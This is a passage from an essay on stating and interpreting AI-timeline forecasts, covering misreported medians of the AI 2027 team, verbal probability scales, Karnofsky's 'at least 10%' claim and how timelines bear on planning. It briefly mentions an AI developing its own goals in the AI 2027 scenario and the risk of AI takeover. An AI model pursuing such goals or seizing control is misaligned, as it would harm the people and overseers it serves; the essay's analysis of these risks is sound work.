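Elapsed time is rarely the only evidence, though. In the example with a falling hazard, the forecaster expected the yearly chance to drop to 3% because growth in computing power would slow. If year five ends without transformative AI but computing power is still tripling annually, that slowdown has not happened, and the forecaster might keep the yearly chance at 10%. Their 10%, 50% and 90% dates would then be years 6, 12 and 27 instead of 8.5, 28 and 81.

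## Stating the forecast and acting on it

Most people learn about a forecast from someone else's summary, which usually has room for only one year. If the next summary uses a different kind of year, such as the median instead of the 10% date, readers may think the forecast has changed when it hasn't, or misjudge how much it has changed.

### One year in a headline

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project found that the Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror had made the same mistake as the Washington Post, comparing the *AI 2027* team's old most likely year with a newer date of a different kind. All four papers also mistook the output of the project's new model for Kokotajlo's view, although the project's website was showing results from Lifland's settings.

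Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and had since moved to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Measuring from the old most likely year, 2027, makes the delay look like three and a half years. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035. A reader who attributed both 2027 and 2035 to Kokotajlo and compared them would find a delay of seven and a half years, three times the real one.

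The website's default date was the model's output when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median of the model's simulations. Suppose that AI requires two stages in a row, each with a constant hazard and a median of 2 years. Adding the medians gives 4 years, but the median of the total time is 4.8 years, because a very slow stage adds more time than a very fast one saves.

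Reporting only the latest change can mislead too. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020 (both reconstructed from the probabilities he gave for 2040). It then moved to 2030 by November 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022. The delay reported in the headlines was small compared with these shifts, and his dates have since moved earlier again.

A scenario is even easier to mistake for a forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team chose what seemed most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in details that were each unlikely. The team thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the goals it has in the story. Most of the story's details could therefore be wrong even if the team's dates were good.

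Naming the median correctly doesn't solve the problem. Ord points out in an essay for Forethought that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years". Kokotajlo's spring forecast gave 35% to the four years from January 2029 to January 2033, so the two years listeners have in mind would get a little under 20%. Listeners would be confident in a range that Kokotajlo thought was probably wrong.

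Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement about dates comes from people describing different parts of similar curves. His own curve, for example, is consistent with saying that AI could transform the world within a few years and with saying that it is more likely to take 10 to 20.

### Words for odds

Early in 1939, soon after physicists learned that uranium nuclei can split, Leo Szilard worried that the splitting might release neutrons and start a chain reaction, which could make a bomb possible. He wanted colleagues to keep this secret. Isidor Rabi passed the message to Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why. As Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that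 if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

Szilard told this story about twenty years later, so the wording may not be exact, but nobody in it disputes the 10%. Fermi's phrase combined a probability with a judgement about how much it mattered, and Rabi accepted the probability but rejected the judgement. Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, which for Fermi meant playing the possibility down and for Szilard meant taking precautions as if it would happen. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in a single afternoon.

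Intelligence agencies have had the same trouble. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the CIA's Sherman Kent, discusses an official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent thought the analysts should have decided how likely the attack was and then found words that conveyed exactly that.

Organisations now try to do this with fixed scales. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence, reserves "remote" for chances of 1–5%, so Fermi's 10% would be "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses some of the same words for different ranges:

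| | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | under 33% |
| Likely | 55–80% | over 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | over 90% |
| Almost certain (IPCC: "virtually certain") | 95–99% | over 99% |

NATO has a third version, in which "likely" means 60–90%, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The IPCC scale is particularly awkward for 10% and 90% dates because both probabilities fall exactly on a boundary.

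Even a reader who knows the scale learns little about the late date from the phrase "very likely". If the hazard is constant and the median is 12 years, then on the US scale arrival is "very unlikely" by any date 1 to 4 years away and "very likely" by any date 28 to 52 years away. That leaves a range of three years for the early date and 24 years for the late one.

Most readers don't know the scale. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the intended probability. They then measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", officially 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the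 words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up helped much less.

The measure is harsh, because someone who answered 10–12% would be inside the official range and still score only 13%. But other research found similar results. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with IPCC sentences in which brackets raised agreement from 27% to 40%, and people opened the linked table only one time in eight. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges worked better than words alone, whether or not the ranges were accompanied by words. Just as people rarely opened the table, the newspapers that went wrong about Kokotajlo may have missed the note in the corner of the website explaining whose settings it was using.

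Each person is fairly consistent in how they use words such as "likely", but according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers interpret words for high probabilities as lower than intended and words for low probabilities as higher than intended. A forecaster who writes "very unlikely by 2029 and very likely by 2090" will therefore probably sound less sure of both than they are.

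"Possible" may be the least useful word for stating a probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026) compared how 19 AI language models turn eleven such expressions into numbers. The models mostly followed human usage, but their numbers for "possible" varied the most, and people have long interpreted the word inconsistently too. Anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise a forecast should therefore check that the summary keeps the numbers.

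Phrases about time are also ambiguous. In an old CIA survey, *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 19% of respondents took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five.

Vague words also make it harder to show that a forecaster was wrong. Anthropic wrote that "we expect" powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and Redwood Research could not tell what probability this meant, because only some of the company's statements sounded like more than 50%. Nobody can score the forecast until Anthropic gives the probability. Suppose powerful AI has not arrived by then. If Anthropic meant 60%, Greenblatt, who said 6%, will have given that outcome 2.4 times as much probability as Anthropic did (94% against 40%). The ratio will be only 1.1 if Anthropic meant 15%.

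### "At least 10%"

Some forecasters give only one bound on a probability. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to decide what the funder Open Philanthropy should work on, estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10%". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

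The claim means that Karnofsky's 10% date was 2036 or earlier, without specifying how much earlier. It includes no median, 90% date or upper limit. Someone could have agreed with it while expecting AI in 2020, or while giving a 10% chance to arrival by 2036 and no chance to arrival in any later year.

Karnofsky added that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would give at least 10%, and highly confident it would give at least 1%. These statements describe how far his estimate might move, not how likely transformative AI is. Suppose he saw a 75% chance that the investigation would end at 20% and a 25% chance that it would end at 4%. His estimate before investigating should be the weighted average, 16%. Saying "at least 10%" would then be true but would leave out more than a third of his estimate.

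A lower bound was enough for his purpose, though, because he had to decide whether AI deserved to be a priority, and a higher figure would only have strengthened the case. He also gave reasons to think he hadn't chosen 10% just to avoid saying zero. For comparison, he gave a 5% or lower chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. His evidence came from surveys, which he distrusted, and from long discussions with three young researchers, including Dario Amodei. He acknowledged that readers who hadn't heard those discussions had little reason to be convinced.

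One-sided claims are hard to score. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036, that will count only slightly against Karnofsky's forecast, and if it has, nobody can say how much credit he deserves. The deadline can also shift when people repeat the claim, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 when he wrote it and would mean 2046 today. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* avoids this shift by restating the claim with the year 2036.

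Karnofsky later used his blog, Cold Takes, to fill in most of the gaps in his 2016 statement. His figures there, which Lifland recalled roughly agreeing with in 2021, put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at only about two thirds. Readers of the 2016 statement could not have known from it that Karnofsky might see a one-in-three chance of no transformative AI this century.

### Which date a decision needs

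Whether to prepare for an emergency depends on the early part of the forecast. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $30 billion of damage if transformative AI arrived in the next few years. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival in that period is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%, regardless of whether the median is 2035 or 2045.

The planner also has to allow for preparation time. If the safeguard takes three years to build and must be ready by a 10% date of 2029, work must start by 2026. Ord warns that a minister who hears that the range is wide may avoid this conclusion by picking whichever date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because it probably won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, which may not happen until it is too late to do much.

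The value of a long project depends on the probability that transformative AI arrives after the project is finished. If the project is useful only when complete, and worthless once transformative AI has arrived, it keeps a share 1 − F(t) of its expected value, where F(t) is the probability of arrival by the completion year t. Ord used this to reconsider writing another book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It would still be better than a quick project if it were more than 1.25 times as valuable before this discount.

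The result depends on whose curve we use. On Ord's curve, a ten-year project keeps about 60% of its expected value, if the curve rises steadily between 2031 and the median. But on Kokotajlo's spring forecast, whose median was 2030, even a five-year project would keep less than half, so it would need to be more than twice as valuable as the quick one to be the better choice. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI.

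The late part of the curve matters to people building something meant to last. Ord notes that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs Western suppliers, and much stronger public feelings about AI. Someone with a 90% date in the 2080s should be wary of plans that work only with today's companies and politicians. They should also avoid public claims that would discredit them if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2035.

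### Hedge across the range, or aim early?

Ord wants people who work on AI risk to spread their efforts across the whole range of possible arrival dates. Ord thinks that governments and universities do too little about early arrival, but that specialists already focus heavily on it and probably undervalue work that takes five years or more.

In a reply to the essay, Greenblatt accepted the wide range but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. Greenblatt's reasons were that if AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the risks will be greater, and planning will be easier because the world will still resemble the present one. Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early.

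Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published two months before Ord's essay, disputes part of this. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027, people have eight more years to build up money, staff and knowledge. Their community has grown by 10–25% a year, which over eight years would make it two to six times as large. The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035, partly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Someone who could cut the risk of AI takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good.

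The note concludes that researchers who can start on takeover risk immediately probably achieve most if AI comes early, while donors achieve more if it comes somewhat later, when there is more to spend money on. Efforts to improve the future in other ways do best if AI is more than ten years off. The note calls its methods rough, and the 30–50% figure rests on guesses about politics that nobody can check.

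Much of the disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt may be about probability. Suppose the chance that AI comes within five years is p, and a unit of effort does k times as much good if it does as if it comes later. Preparing for early arrival is then the better choice when p × k is greater than 1 − p. With Ord's 20%, k has to be above 4. Greenblatt gave 50% to full automation of AI research within five years, so k only has to be above 1. Their milestones differ, and Greenblatt's should come first, which accounts for some of the gap between their probabilities.

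Putting all effort into the better bet makes sense only if extra effort never becomes less useful. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best share for early work is pk / (pk + 1 − p). When k is 2, that share is one third under Ord's forecast and two thirds under Greenblatt's, so both forecasts support putting substantial effort into each case. These shares apply to the whole field, and individuals can still specialise.

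Events since the spring support giving early work a larger share than Ord's figures imply, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that early automation of research is more likely than it seemed. The findings are much weaker evidence about k, and they don't justify abandoning slow projects, whose value comes from cases where the acceleration stalls.

### A model statement

Forecasters should put the information readers need next to the dates instead of scattering it. Lifland and colleagues did this well in August 2026 when they put their condition, "as fast as is technically feasible", in the sentence that introduced their forecasts. ODNI tells analysts to explain how a judgement has changed and to name signs that would alter it. A forecaster can do the same, and can also give the previous dates so that journalists compare the new median with the old one.

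When there is room for only one sentence, it should still contain three numbers, for example: "There is a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2038, but also a 10% chance that we'll still be waiting in 2095." The full version, with invented figures, might read:

> In this forecast, made in December 2026, AI has a 10% chance of doubling the worldwide rate of technological progress by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by the end of 2038 and a 90% chance by the end of 2095. The doubling is relative to 2015–2025 and counts as having happened when most members of a named panel of economists and historians of technology judge that it has. The dates are unconditional. They already allow for war, regulation and deliberate slowdowns, including a 15% chance of an international pause that lasts at least ten years. The most likely single year is 2033, but the chance of arrival in that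 year is only 6%. The chance that the event ever happens is 94%, and the other 6% covers a permanent ban and the collapse of civilisation. The previous forecast, made in June 2026 for the same event and on the same terms, gave 2031, 2041 and 2095. The first two dates moved because AI sped up research at one leading company more than expected. If AI completes month-long research projects without help at two or more companies by the end of 2027, the 10% date will move to 2029 and the median to about 2035. If the speedup in research is no greater by then than it is now, they will move to about 2032 and 2042. A signed agreement between the United States and China to stop training larger models would move the median to the late 2040s and leave no 90% date before 2100.
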